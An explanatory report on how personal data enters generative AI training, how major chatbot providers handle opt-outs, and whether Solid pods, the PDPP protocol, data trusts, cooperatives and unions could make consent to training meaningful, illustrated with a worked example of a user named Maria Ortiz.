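# Whether User-Held Data Stores Could Give People Real Control Over AI Training

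## How personal data gets into AI training, and what control over it would mean

Personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person, such as a name and address, a photograph, a forum post or a question typed into a search box. Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text and images from very large collections of examples, many of which contain personal data. The companies that build the models decide what to collect, and the people whose data it is can usually do no more than switch off a setting. Technologists and lawyers have proposed that people instead keep their data in a store of their own, or hand it to an organisation that acts for them, so that developers have to ask permission to use it. Whether this could make consent to AI training meaningful depends first on how personal data gets into training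 collections.

Training an AI model means using data to adjust its internal numbers, called weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides the work into preparing the data, pre-training, post-training, and further evaluation and improvement after release. Pre-training builds a general model from a very broad collection of data. Most of the later work is fine-tuning, which adapts the model using smaller, more carefully selected datasets.

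### The routes into training

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists four sources of personal data in its disclosure about AI training: publicly available data, datasets it buys or licenses from third parties, public posts on its own platforms, and people's conversations with its AI. It says the data may include names and other details that people have shared.

The oldest of these routes is scraping, in which automated programs called crawlers copy public web pages in bulk. xAI (2025), the developer of the chatbot Grok, pre-trained its model mainly on such public information, and acknowledges that it may incidentally include personal information, for example about politicians and celebrities. Microsoft also trains on web crawls, but excludes paywalled sources and sites that have opted out by industry-standard methods. Only whoever runs a site can opt it out, so someone named in a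 local newspaper report or on a running club's results page cannot do so themselves.

Platforms don't need a crawler to collect their users' posts, because they already hold them. X, formerly Twitter, may share with xAI its users' public posts, the record of who reposted and engaged with them, public audio conversations and public profiles. Making an account private keeps its posts out. Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* describes new terms under which LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns, trains content-generating features on members' data. In Europe, the terms rely on legitimate interest, a legal ground that does not require consent. Companies can also train on users' activity, as Microsoft does with Bing searches, news reading on MSN and clicks on advertisements, after removing identifying details.

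Conversations with chatbots are a third, more intimate route. ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations with it, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and the same terms cover Codex, the company's coding agent. Users often discuss other people in these conversations. A user who asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact also shares the contact's data, and the contact's own privacy settings do not apply to that chat.

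Developers also license or buy data from publishers, data brokers and platforms. Reddit, for example, sells developers access to its users' posts. The people whose data is sold need not be party to the deal.

The balance between these routes is changing. In *Is Google using your searches to train its AI?*, Min (2026) describes how AI companies now seek training data from people's everyday use of digital services as well as from the scraped web. The article was prompted by Google's new settings for Search, Maps, Translate and related services, which let the company save users' searches and the images, files and recordings they upload, and train models on them. Using people's activity in this way is older than generative AI. Google's reCAPTCHA test once had web users decipher words from scanned books and newspapers that computers could not read. The shift still matters for user control because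 a public web page has already left its author's hands, whereas a search history or chat log is tied to a named account, so the company could identify the user and ask for permission.

### What training does to a record

Suppose a developer collects a web page containing the sentence "Maria Ortiz, a dentist in Leeds, keeps bees." The developer first cleans the collected data. Meta removes duplicates and low-quality material and de-identifies some of the data, while Microsoft removes names, phone numbers and addresses from its consumer data. Software then splits the remaining data into tokens, which are words, parts of words or small pieces of an image or video. Meta generally trains its models on trillions of tokens.

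The model works through the text by predicting each token from the ones before it. After "keeps" it gives a probability to every token it knows, and the training program measures how far that prediction fell short of the word that actually follows. For each weight, the program then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made "bees" more likely, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In its simplest form the rule is

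w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

Here w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, g(t) is the gradient (the direction in which the error on the current batch of text rises fastest), and η is a small number that sets the step size. The finished model is the starting weights minus the sum of all the steps.

Because the trained weights are a sum of many updates, nobody can point to where Maria Ortiz's sentence is in them. Her sentence changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, and an enormous number of other texts, from beekeeping manuals to dental advice, changed the same weights. Even with a perfect log of her sentence's update, the developer couldn't remove its influence just by subtracting that update. Each gradient depends on the weights left by earlier steps, so her sentence also slightly altered the starting point for every later step.

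AI companies tend to present the way models learn as reassuring. xAI explains that the model does not refer to or access the pretraining data once training is over, and Microsoft states that its models learn general relationships in language and do not store the original material. These are fair descriptions of how the models work, but they do not show that a model can never repeat its training data. Microsoft also tests its models and builds filters to stop them from reproducing training data, which would have little purpose if this never happened. *Are we the data?* (2026), a study by the financial information company S&P Global, warns that attackers can potentially extract training data from models. A model may therefore be able to reproduce a record even though no one can locate that record inside it.

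Deleting the original file does not change a trained model's weights. S&P Global reports that data is widely considered functionally impossible to withdraw once it has been used in training. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence without retraining the model from scratch.

### Training is different from reading

An assistant can also use personal data without training on it. When someone asks a chatbot what time their flight leaves, the software around the model fetches the booking email and adds its text to the question, and the model answers from both. The model's weights don't change, so if the company then deletes its copy of the email, the model retains nothing of it.

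Grok can search and read public posts on X in real time to answer a question, and X may separately pass the same posts to xAI for training. On Microsoft's consumer Copilot, a user can refuse training but keep personalisation, so the assistant remembers details from earlier conversations while Microsoft leaves those conversations out of its training data.

Many data-store products let people control only who reads their data, such as which app or assistant may look at their calendar or health records. That power is real, but it extends to training only if whoever reads the data keeps no copy for later, and company policies on this differ. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes raw content that Claude draws from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the conversation. Google is less strict about apps that people connect to its search services,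 and may use that data to improve its services for everyone, including by training generative models. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google may also use a picture that a user shares from Google Photos with Gemini to improve its services, if the relevant setting is on. A company's terms can therefore turn permission to read into permission to train, without any change in the data store.

### What the main services do by default

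An opt-in rule requires a company to get a person's agreement before using their data, while an opt-out rule lets the company use it unless the person objects. Opt-out is now the norm for consumer chatbots. According to AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, a tracker of vendors' official terms last checked on 2 December 2026, 15 of 27 AI tools train on user data by default, nine do not, and three depend on a setting. The 15 include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. The tracker lists Microsoft Copilot among the nine, which conflicts with Microsoft's own page for consumers, possibly because the tracker is describing the business version.

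Anthropic originally did not train Claude on consumer chats by default. In August 2025 it changed its terms, and users had to accept or refuse training by 28 September to keep using the service, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* describes training as something users choose to allow, but S&P Global, comparing the terms in force in March 2026, found that both Anthropic and OpenAI train by default unless the consumer opts out. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* sets a retention period of five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who do not.

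Google bases the initial state of its new search settings on users' earlier settings. The history setting is on for anyone who had an older control, Web & App Activity, switched on, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. For Gemini, Google turns on the Keep Activity setting by default for everyone aged 18 or over.

Whether people can opt out of Meta's AI training depends on where they live. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (November 2024) reported that the company offered no opt-out outside Brazil and Europe. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on EU adults' public posts and on chats with its assistant, and said that people in the EU could object to the use of their public data.

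The table sets out each company's own account of its terms for consumers.

| Service | Default | What a refusal covers | Company's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | New conversations | OpenAI, 13 March 2026; OpenAI, current version without a fixed date |
| Claude | On unless the user refuses | New chats, and stored chats in future training runs | Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, undated |
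| Gemini | On for adults | Future chats | Google, 26 October 2026 |
| Google Search, Maps and related services | Follows the user's earlier setting | Future activity | Google, undated, during the 2026 rollout |
| Microsoft Copilot (consumer) | On, except in six countries | Future conversations | Microsoft, undated |
| Grok app and website | On | New conversations | xAI, 12 May 2025 |
| X (public posts and Grok chats) | On | Training by xAI; no mention of models already trained | X, undated |
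| Facebook, Instagram and Meta AI | On | In the EU, public data | Meta, April 2025 |

The Swiss data protection authority, the FDPIC, examined X's default. It concluded that X complied with Swiss law by offering an opt-out, which it had introduced on 16 July 2024.

Almost every refusal in the table applies only from the moment the user makes it. Anthropic goes somewhat further than the rest by also excluding a user's stored chats from future training runs. It is also the most explicit that the data stays in models it has already trained and in training that has already begun. When a user deletes a chat, Google still keeps any copy that human reviewers have already seen, disconnected from the account, for up to three years.

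Opt-outs also have exceptions. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. Feedback on Gemini can include the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic may still use conversations flagged by its safety systems to improve its safety models. X warns that its opt-out does not stop Grok from learning through the normal use of features it powers, such as recommendations. A company may also have several separate training settings. The ChatGPT setting does not cover training on full coding environments in Codex, which has its own control, and turning off training in Gemini does not turn it off in Google Search.

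Signing out can have opposite effects at different firms. Microsoft does not train on the conversations of people who use Copilot without an account, but xAI does not let signed-out users in some regions outside the EU and UK opt out of training.

Business customers get better terms. OpenAI does not train on their data unless they opt in, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services. In S&P Global's survey, 40% of multinational companies used contracts to limit what vendors may collect and train on, compared with 27% of local and national companies. Opt-in seems workable for consumers too, since Google trains on Gemini voice and video recordings only if the user turns that setting on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, says in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to refuse training. Data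 stores and similar systems aim to go further by moving the decision out of the companies' settings menus altogether.

### Stores, trusts, cooperatives and unions

A personal data store is a storage service that a person runs or chooses. Apps and companies must ask permission to read the person's data there. A fitness app, for instance, would read and write a running log in the store and keep no copy of its own. Some stores, called pods, follow Solid, an open technical standard started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web.

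In a data trust, trustees manage people's data or data rights under a legal duty to act in those people's interest. People leave the daily decisions to the trustees, much as members of a pension scheme do, but have a legal claim against them if they serve someone else's interests instead.

Members of a data cooperative own and govern the organisation that manages their data. They might vote on whether a university may study the pooled records, or whether an AI developer may train on them and at what price.

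A data union pools its members' data or data rights to bargain over their use, as a trade union bargains over labour. Some data unions run on blockchain tokens and are called data DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations). The categories overlap in practice, since a cooperative that negotiates with developers also acts as a data union. "Data intermediary" is the general term for any body that stands between people and those who use their data.

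### Five tests of meaningful consent

A person can click "accept" without having any control over how their data is used. From here on, consent to training counts as meaningful to the extent that it passes five tests. Each test is a matter of degree, and an arrangement can do well on one while failing another badly.

A person's control has reach if it covers the data that developers actually train on. Someone who keeps a family photograph in a personal data store controls that copy, but not the one on a cousin's public Instagram account.

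Understanding means that the person knows what they are agreeing to, including that training on data differs from reading it and that the effects of training last. S&P Global calls consent essentially meaningless without this understanding, and says modern terms of service are too long and dense to expect consumers to read them. A Gemini user who sees a switch labelled "Keep activity" could easily think it only controls saved history and never learn that it also controls whether Google trains on their chats.

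Free choice means that a person can refuse training without losing anything unrelated to it. Turning that same switch off disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Photos and Google Maps, whereas a Copilot user can refuse training and keep a personalised assistant.

Enforcement means making the company that receives the data comply with a refusal or with any condition attached to a permission. If a recruitment app had permission to read someone's employment history but also copied it into a training set, that person would need a way to find out and an authority able to make the company stop.

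Withdrawal concerns whether people who change their minds can affect what has already been done with their data. A Claude user who turns training off today keeps their old chats out of the next model, but those chats stay in the current one if Anthropic has already trained on them.

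## The case for personal data stores

When people sign up for an online service, they accept one long set of terms that covers whatever the company may later do with their data, and the company keeps the data on its own servers. Supporters of personal data stores want to require a company to say which data it wants, and why, before it can read any of it.

Tim Berners-Lee co-founded Inrupt, which sells Solid software, and the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that maintains the Solid standard. He is also Inrupt's chief technology officer. In July 2026 he and colleagues from both organisations took part in a webinar for data managers, and EDM Association's *One copy of the truth* (2026) contains the panel's written answers to the audience. The panel points out that a company's right to pass data to advertisers is now included somewhere in terms that users must accept whole, and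 that users cannot see what the company does afterwards. With Solid, they would share particular pieces of data for a particular purpose, and could change that decision at any time. The panel admits that no technology stops a company from copying what it has read. It argues that a company that went beyond the stated purpose would be breaking a specific agreement, with records to show it, whereas today the same conduct is "business as usual".

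The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, an Inrupt executive, argue in *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* that privacy laws try to keep data confidential but do nothing to keep it accurate. The essay appeared on Inrupt's blog before it ran on Schneier on Security. They cite a 2019 audit in which at least 40% of the personal attributes supplied by data brokers were "not at all" accurate. When the journalist Julia Angwin sent corrections to the major brokers, many of the errors came back within six months. Correcting copies one by one is hopeless if hundreds of companies hold and trade them. If every app read from a single record in the person's store, the person would only have to correct that record.

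The essay's main example is medical. A patient referred to a cardiologist would share only the relevant records, for a limited time, and the cardiologist would add signed findings to the patient's store. Of the uses the essay describes, the closest to AI training is medical research, where patients could choose which studies to join, what each study could see, and for how long.

There is also an argument from numbers. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, observe that direct transfers between services become unmanageable as services multiply. If each of n services exchanges data with every other, there are

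n(n − 1)/2

connections. Three services need three, and seven need 21. Someone with 80 services would have 3,160 connections to keep track of, any of which could leak. With a store in the middle, each service needs a single connection, to the store.

### A request for six months of chat logs

Suppose Maria Ortiz, the beekeeping dentist from the training example, uses a chatbot to draft messages in Spanish to her relatives and keeps the conversations in a pod. *Decentralized Generative AI Framework with Solid*, by Adi, Anggita and Kurniawan, describes DIKE-Chat, a prototype that saves each message to the user's pod along with the time, the conversation it belongs to and the model that wrote it. A developer now asks Maria for six months' access to her chat logs to fine-tune a translation model.

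The developer first needs an identity that Maria's pod server can check. In Solid this is a WebID, a web address that identifies a person or organisation and leads to their profile. The developer's software then logs in with Solid-OIDC, which builds on OpenID Connect, a common standard for signing in to one site with an account from another. The pod server relies on an identity provider to confirm who is asking and which application they are using (Solid Project, *Solid-OIDC*, 2021). A successful login shows that the request comes from the holder of that WebID, but not whether the holder keeps promises.

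Next, the server looks for a rule granting this WebID access. Solid has two systems for such rules. Solid Project's *Web Access Control* attaches a list of permissions to a file or folder. Each entry allows someone to read, write, append (add to a file without changing the rest) or control (change the permissions themselves). Maria gives the developer "read" permission on her chat-log folder, and the files inside inherit the rule. The alternative, Access Control Policy, also lets her block specific people or restrict access to a particular application.

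Neither system has a place for the purpose of the access, as *'I Consent to These Terms'* (2023), a legal and technical study of Solid, demonstrates. Researchers have therefore added a further layer using the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard for writing permissions and prohibitions in a form that software can process. ODRL comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. It has no terms of its own for data protection, so the researchers combine it with the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared list of terms for purposes, kinds of data and legal grounds. In ordinary words, Maria's policy might look like this:

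| Part of the policy | Content |
|---|---|
| Giver | Maria's WebID |
| Recipient | The developer's WebID |
| Data | The chat-log folder |
| Purpose | Fine-tuning a translation model |
| Condition | Until 5 June 2027 |
| Prohibition | Passing the data to anyone else |

The developer describes its request in the same format, and software compares the two. If the request fits within what Maria allows, the pod can open without prompting her again. If it matches one of her prohibitions, the pod stays shut. The pod records the result either way. A match doesn't have to be exact. In the example from *'I Consent to These Terms'*, a person who allows medical research on their health records also allows a study of high blood pressure. Automatic matching saves Maria from answering every request, but she might never hear about a particular one. Consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),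 the EU's main data protection law, must be specific and informed, and lawyers still disagree about whether an automatic match can meet that standard.

The developer's software can now read the files. A log entry would record the date, the files, the recipient and the terms. Solid's access rules do not produce such a log by themselves, but according to the EDM Association panel, whoever sets up a Solid system can add auditing tools. DPVCG's *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* explains how to write machine-readable consent records in a common format and give people receipts.

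In March, Maria deletes the access rule, and the developer's next request fails. Deleting the rule doesn't affect any copies the developer has already made or any model it has already trained on them.

The policy layer is the weak point in this sequence. A pod server meets the Solid standard if it supports either kind of access rule, so it can comply fully without processing Maria's ODRL policy. The standard is also unfinished. Solid Project's *Solid Technical Reports* lists the core protocol and Web Access Control as community drafts, although a W3C working group called Linked Web Storage is now developing a formal recommendation.

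### The Personal Data Portability Protocol

OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets someone connect their calendar to a travel app without giving the app their calendar password. An extension, RFC 9396, lets the app specify in detail the access it is requesting, where older requests used a broad label such as "read calendar". The Personal Data Portability Protocol (PDPP) is a draft set of rules for applying both to personal data. It gives developers, data stores and users a common format for permissions, wherever the data is stored.

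The Vana Foundation, which belongs to a company whose network pools users' data for AI, started PDPP and supplies its three maintainers. In August 2026 the project became a lab at LF Decentralized Trust, part of the Linux Foundation, and the draft then went out for public comment. A working group reviewed the draft in four open sessions that month, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Introducing PDP-Connect*. Vana (2026) reports that most members of the technical committee are independent of the company and that public review would run until 1 October.

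The April version of the draft, PDPP's *Protocol* (2026), divides the work between two servers, which may run on the same machine. An authorization server shows Maria the developer's request and, if she agrees, issues a "grant", a fixed record of what she agreed to. A resource server holds her data and checks every attempt to read it against the grant. For the translation model, the grant could contain these terms:

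| Term | Maria's grant | What holds the developer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stream (a named collection of records) | Messages | The server checks every request |
| Fields | Text and date | The server checks every request |
| Period covered | Messages since 1 June 2026 | The server checks every request |
| Expiry | 5 June 2027 | The server refuses later requests |
| Purpose | AI training | The developer's word |
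| Retention | Delete after six months | The developer's word |
| Other commitments | No sharing with partners | The developer's word |

Writing the terms out like this shows that "six months' access" is ambiguous. It could mean that the developer may retrieve data for six months, that it may see only six months of messages, or that it must delete its copies after six months. PDPP has a separate field for each. The server can enforce the first two limits, but it has to rely on the developer to delete the copies.

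The draft also says that the screen on which Maria decides must show the terms the authorization server enforces separately from the developer's promises, and label those promises as the developer's own. The server should also mark an app as unverified if it has no independent reason to trust the app. Such a screen would clearly help people understand their choice better than a switch such as Gemini's, which covers saved history and training together. It would do less to make the choice free, since a translation app could still refuse to serve anyone who declined its training request.

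If Maria revokes the grant, the resource server must start refusing the developer's requests within 60 seconds. PDPP has no standard message for asking the developer to delete the data it already has. PDPP's *Deferred Concerns* (2026) lists this as a problem for later versions, along with digital signatures that would make a grant hard to forge. The draft doesn't define a format for access logs either, so the promised logging also depends on whoever runs the store.

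Maria also cannot limit a grant to messages in Spanish, because PDPP does not yet support conditions on content. She would have to select the messages one by one, or hope that the software that imports her chats offers Spanish messages as a separate stream. A developer's request that leaves out fields and dates covers everything in the stream. PDPP's list of open problems calls such defaults "privacy-hostile" and favors the approach of Open Banking, the system for sharing bank data with apps, in which a request must name each permission. The draft's sample grant for a personal AI agent covers all of a user's conversations and messages and never expires.

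### Can a permission say "read but do not train"?

Maria might be happy to let an assistant read her chats to answer a question, but not to let its maker train on them. Web Access Control cannot express this distinction because its single "read" permission covers any later use of the data. Access Control Policy can limit who reads the data and with which app, but it has no term for training either.

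An ODRL policy can combine a permission with a prohibition, so Maria could allow use of her chats for answering her questions and forbid their use for training. She and the developer would need to use the same term for training, but the Data Privacy Vocabulary has an extension for AI, and ODRL lets communities add their own terms. However, the software compares her policy with the purpose the developer declares, so a developer that declares "answering questions" and then trains on the chats would pass the check.

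PDPP comes closer in one way, because it has a purpose code for AI training, and the authorization server must get the person's explicit agreement before issuing a grant with that code. No other purpose has this requirement, so the standard in effect makes training opt-in. But PDPP has no field for prohibitions. Maria can approve access for a personal agent, which has its own code, and the developer can add a written promise not to train.

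A developer could also avoid the opt-in rule without lying. PDPP lets developers invent their own purpose codes, and a server is not allowed to reject a request merely because the code is unfamiliar. A request for "service improvement" would therefore not trigger the opt-in rule, even if the improvement consisted of training. This is a real risk because Google's terms already count training generative models as a way of improving its services. A server's operator could prevent this by refusing vague purposes under its own policy, which the draft permits.

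### Personal agents as a reason to keep a store

Solid has long struggled for adoption because people have little reason to fill a pod while few apps use one, and developers have little reason to support pods while most are empty. When someone at the July webinar asked what had changed after ten years, the EDM Association panel pointed to the W3C group and to generative AI, which makes Solid software quicker to build and gives people a new use for a pod.

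Inrupt's example is Charlie, its AI assistant built on Solid. An ordinary app needs particular data in a particular format, so it can do little with a half-empty pod. A conversational assistant can use almost any data, such as a calendar, a receipt or a doctor's letter, so a pod would be useful before it held much. The assistant also adds chat logs and "memories" about the user to the pod, which makes later conversations more useful.

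Vana applies the same reasoning to data portability in general. Laws gave people the right to move their data years ago, but the platforms had no reason to build a common way of doing it. Now AI products need information about their users, which is scattered across many services. In ITPro's *What is the Solid Project and what could it mean for businesses?*, Jesse Wright, who leads Solid at the ODI, suggests that pods could serve as the memory of AI agents. Scott McIntosh, who runs an AI consultancy, expects the agent to manage the permissions too. People would tell it what they are comfortable sharing, and it would grant access and revoke it when the job was done. This would answer the objection that hardly anyone would want to write a policy like Maria's, but she would have to trust an AI agent to refuse requests on her behalf.

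Inrupt and Vana both have products to sell, and neither offers evidence that agents have brought large numbers of people to pods. DIKE-Chat, an academic prototype by Adi and colleagues, provides some evidence that the idea works technically. It lets users switch between ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Llama, Kimi and Qwen while keeping their history in a pod. On five questions about public transport, human reviewers scored the system 4.8 out of 5 for relevance, against 5 for GPT alone. In longer conversations it scored 21 out of 25, three points behind GPT, mostly because changing models midway made the replies less coherent and uneven in style. The test was tiny and the GPT model was already old. Still, the small drop in quality suggests that a person could change AI provider without starting again.

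DIKE-Chat also sends text from the pod to the model the user selects. If another company runs that model, the company receives the text under its own terms, which may allow training. So even if an agent gives Maria a good reason to keep her chats in a pod, the developers she most wants to control could still receive them.

Fenwick and colleagues would avoid this by bringing the AI to the data. People would gather data from all their services into a private environment and run AI apps there, so that the data stays with them. They regard Inrupt's pods as a half-measure built mainly for companies, which set up a pod for each customer and so create another copy of the customer's data. Two of the four writers have an interest in the matter. Paulius Jurcys co-founded Prifina, which builds user-held data systems of this kind, and Michael Fertik runs a venture capital firm.

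Their harshest charge, that data in these pods is accessible by default, is weakly supported. According to the article they cite, people can revoke access to most kinds of data, with exceptions for compliance and governance. Their criticism of whom the pods serve is better supported. The EDM Association panel assures companies that adopting Solid does not mean giving up their data, and describes "managed" systems in which the pod provider decides which apps may connect. If Maria's bank provided her pod on those terms, she would have a say over her data, but the bank would decide which apps could ask her for it.

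### What companies would gain

A store gives people little control over training unless developers are willing to request access to it, so supporters also have to show how developers would benefit. Ahmad Shadid, founder of the AI research lab O Foundation, makes the boldest claims, telling ITPro that companies would face less liability, get better data and have a clearer legal basis for AI training. Wright adds that companies would save the cost of storing user data and managing logins. A new fitness app could start with three years of a runner's history from Strava or Garmin. The EDM Association panel promises companies a fuller picture of each customer and an easier way to share data with partners, with the customer's consent. None of them quantifies these benefits.

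The savings and the lower liability are plausible for an app that reads a record when needed and keeps no copy. A company that doesn't hold a customer's medical history cannot lose it in a breach. They are much less plausible for training, because a developer that fine-tunes a model on chat logs from 10,000 pods will normally gather them in one place first, and then has to protect the same store of sensitive data as before.

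The argument that pods could provide better data is more promising, at least for records that someone else has vouched for. A diagnosis signed by a hospital and read from the patient's own pod should be more reliable than a data broker's guess. But pod owners can edit their files, so without a signature from the chatbot's provider, the translation developer could not be sure that Maria's chat logs were genuine.

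The legal argument also has some merit, because a dated permission that names a purpose is better evidence of agreement than a ticked box under forty pages of terms. But *'I Consent to These Terms'* stresses that giving access to a pod and consenting under the GDPR are separate acts. A developer might have access without valid consent if Maria did not understand the request or had no real choice. It might also rely on one of the GDPR's five other legal grounds, such as legitimate interest. Shadid counts explicit, revocable consent as an advantage of pods, but a developer about to spend heavily on training a model may prefer a ground that doesn't require Maria's agreement to a permission she can revoke.

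## The case for data trusts, cooperatives and unions

A pod lets Maria Ortiz refuse a developer, but her refusal barely affects the developer. Suppose six months of her chats come to 200,000 tokens and the developer trains on 10 trillion. Her share is one part in 50 million, and the model would be practically the same without it. She can't bargain over the terms, and reading them would hardly be worth an evening of her time. Supporters of data trusts, cooperatives and unions argue that people need representatives who can refuse on behalf of thousands at once and have the expertise to know when they should.

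*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing. Companies gather valuable data through billions of small exchanges, providing services in return, and the individual has no bargaining power in these exchanges. A body that controls a large pool of data can limit who copies it, and so can ask for a price or a condition. The paper is mainly about people who produce information for a living, such as journalists and researchers, but it also covers the records that people leave when they use chatbots.

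People's data also overlaps. A group email belongs as much to its recipients as to its sender, as the political economist Divya Siddarth points out in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Someone who sends a DNA sample to a testing company also reveals something about their siblings. *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (Henderson and Prewitt, 2023) describes a resulting race to the bottom, in which people sell first and for less because they expect a relative to sell the information anyway. Economists call such effects on other people data externalities, and a group can take them into account, while a lone seller has no reason to.

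Exercising data rights individually also takes work. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) cites a study of people's requests to see the data organisations held on them. A substantial proportion of the organisations did not comply with the law, and some large ones reported that they had never received such a request, although the right was more than 15 years old. A professional who made these requests for thousands of people would be much harder to ignore.

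Most of these proposed institutions do not exist yet, and several of the arguments for them come from people linked to the RadicalxChange Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for collective control of data. Matt Prewitt, who co-wrote two of the works above, heads the foundation, and Siddarth was a researcher there.

### The data trust

In an ordinary trust, one person holds something valuable for the benefit of another. English courts developed trusts some 700 years ago, partly to help crusaders who had signed over their land before leaving and could not get it back. Delacroix and Lawrence propose data trusts in which members place their data rights in the trust and are also its beneficiaries. The trustees follow written terms that members accept when they join.

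Trustees owe members a fiduciary duty of undivided loyalty. They may take a salary but may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with those of the members. An ordinary duty of care is weaker, since it requires only reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted loyally and prudently, and a court can enforce the trust.

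The loyalty rule determines who can be a trustee. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that technology companies take on fiduciary duties towards their users. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company which profits from its users' data would be like a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs they prescribe. On this view, OpenAI could not be a trustee for ChatGPT users. The same logic seems to rule out a trustee whose pay rises with every training licence they sign.

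Members would choose among many trusts. One might favour medical research, another might seek the highest payment, and a third might refuse almost everything. Members who disagreed with their trust's decisions could switch to another. Leaving is harder when the data concerns several people, as with a smart speaker that records a whole household. Delacroix and Lawrence would let each trust set its own procedure for separating such data. Writing in 2019, they did not discuss how members could withdraw their data from a model already trained on it.

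A trust does not have to store anything. Maria could keep her chats in her pod and let the trustees answer requests for them. She would then have to understand one set of terms well, instead of judging every developer separately as she would with a pod alone. She could also choose at a calm moment. Doctors often ask patients who are waiting for a diagnosis to join a study, and a patient who already belonged to a trust would have thought about it beforehand.

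### The data cooperative

In *Data Cooperatives* (2019), Hardjono and Pentland model data cooperatives on credit unions, which are not-for-profit financial institutions owned by their customers. Almost 100 million Americans belonged to one at the time. Credit unions already handle sensitive records, and most of them share software through regional associations, so Hardjono and Pentland expected that data cooperatives could spread quickly by building on credit unions.

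Members elect the cooperative's leaders and agree its bylaws, including the rules on who may use their data. The cooperative owes them a fiduciary duty, as trustees would, but members can also vote its leaders out. The difference between a trust and a cooperative can be small, because a trust's terms can require trustees to consult members continuously. Each member has a personal data store, which they may keep with the cooperative or elsewhere, and can remove data from it or suspend access at any time.

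A data cooperative would aim to learn from its members' data more than to sell it. Drivers for Uber and Lyft could pool their records to find out whether they earn the same for similar journeys. An outside organisation would send an algorithm to the cooperative, whose staff would check it for bias and privacy risks, explain it to members in plain language and run it inside the data stores of those who agreed. The organisation would receive only a combined answer, such as average hourly earnings, and the records would stay in the members' data stores.

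Hardjono and Pentland's rule about combined answers is an awkward fit for AI training, which they were not writing about. An average over 10,000 drivers reveals very little about any one of them. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 people's chats is also a combined result in a sense, but it contains far more information and might repeat parts of those chats. A cooperative that wanted to allow training would need a way to test a model before releasing its weights.

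### The data union and the data strike

In 2018 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl called for organisations to stand between technology companies and the people who supply their data. Vincent and colleagues apply that idea to AI. They expect existing unions, professional bodies and online communities to become bargaining organisations, and do not prescribe a single structure for them. Henderson and Prewitt are more specific about their version, the data coalition, which would be a fiduciary and answer democratically to its members. Members could opt in or out and belong to several coalitions at once.

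Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, an essay set in an imagined future, describes what belonging to a data coalition might be like. Members vote directly or through delegates and can leave for another coalition. But if a coalition fails to reach terms with Slack, the workplace messaging service, its members lose access to Slack. Maria, one of the members, might have accepted Slack's terms herself. The coalition would therefore give her more bargaining power but less freedom to make her own deal. Trade union members accept much the same trade-off when they strike.

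Researchers use "data leverage" to mean the power people have over a company because it depends on their data. In a data strike, many users withhold their data together by leaving a service, deleting what they can or refusing to let the company train on it. Users can also give their data to a competitor. A strike affects only future models, so it should most hurt companies that need a steady supply of new data.

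Chatbot opt-outs have made one kind of data strike unusually easy to join. A ChatGPT user can switch off training and keep using the service, so a union could ask a million members to opt out on the same day, then offer to have them switch training back on in return for better terms. Gemini users would give up more, because they would lose the connection to Gmail and other Google apps. A company could respond to a strike by making its opt-out harder to use.

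When Duncan (2023) surveyed data unions in *Data protection beyond data rights*, they were still far from this kind of power. Most were advocacy groups that companies did not treat as anyone's official representative. Some DAOs did sell members' data, but Duncan doubts that ordinary people would keep voting in repeated referendums about it.

### A negotiation from start to finish

Suppose Maria joins a cooperative of 50,000 people who use chatbots in two languages, and the translation developer wants their chats. The members first sign a mandate that sets out which data it covers and what their representatives may agree to without asking them. The representatives might be able to approve fine-tuning a translation model on their own, but they would need a members' vote to let the developer resell the chats.

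The cooperative next has to obtain the chats, or at least the power to withhold them. Members could export them from the chatbot company or demand a copy under data protection law. The GDPR gives a company a month to answer such a demand, but Delacroix and Lawrence think trusts would need automated answers within milliseconds. The cooperative could also leave the chats in members' pods and control the permissions. Either way, members would have to turn off training in the chatbot, or the company that runs it would keep getting the same data for free.

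Then the two sides discuss terms. Vincent and colleagues list limits on what the developer may build, duties to report on its use of the data, and future payment. To set a price, both sides need an estimate of how much the data improves the model. The simplest measure is

value of the pool = score with the pool − score without it

If the translation model scores 80 with the cooperative's chats and 74 without them, the pool adds six points. If the developer leaves out only Maria's chats, the score stays at 80. The same is true of every other member, so the members' individual contributions add up to roughly zero, not six. This gives members a reason to bargain collectively. It also means that the cooperative cannot divide the money by leaving out one member's chats at a time and measuring the effect, so it needs a rule such as equal shares.

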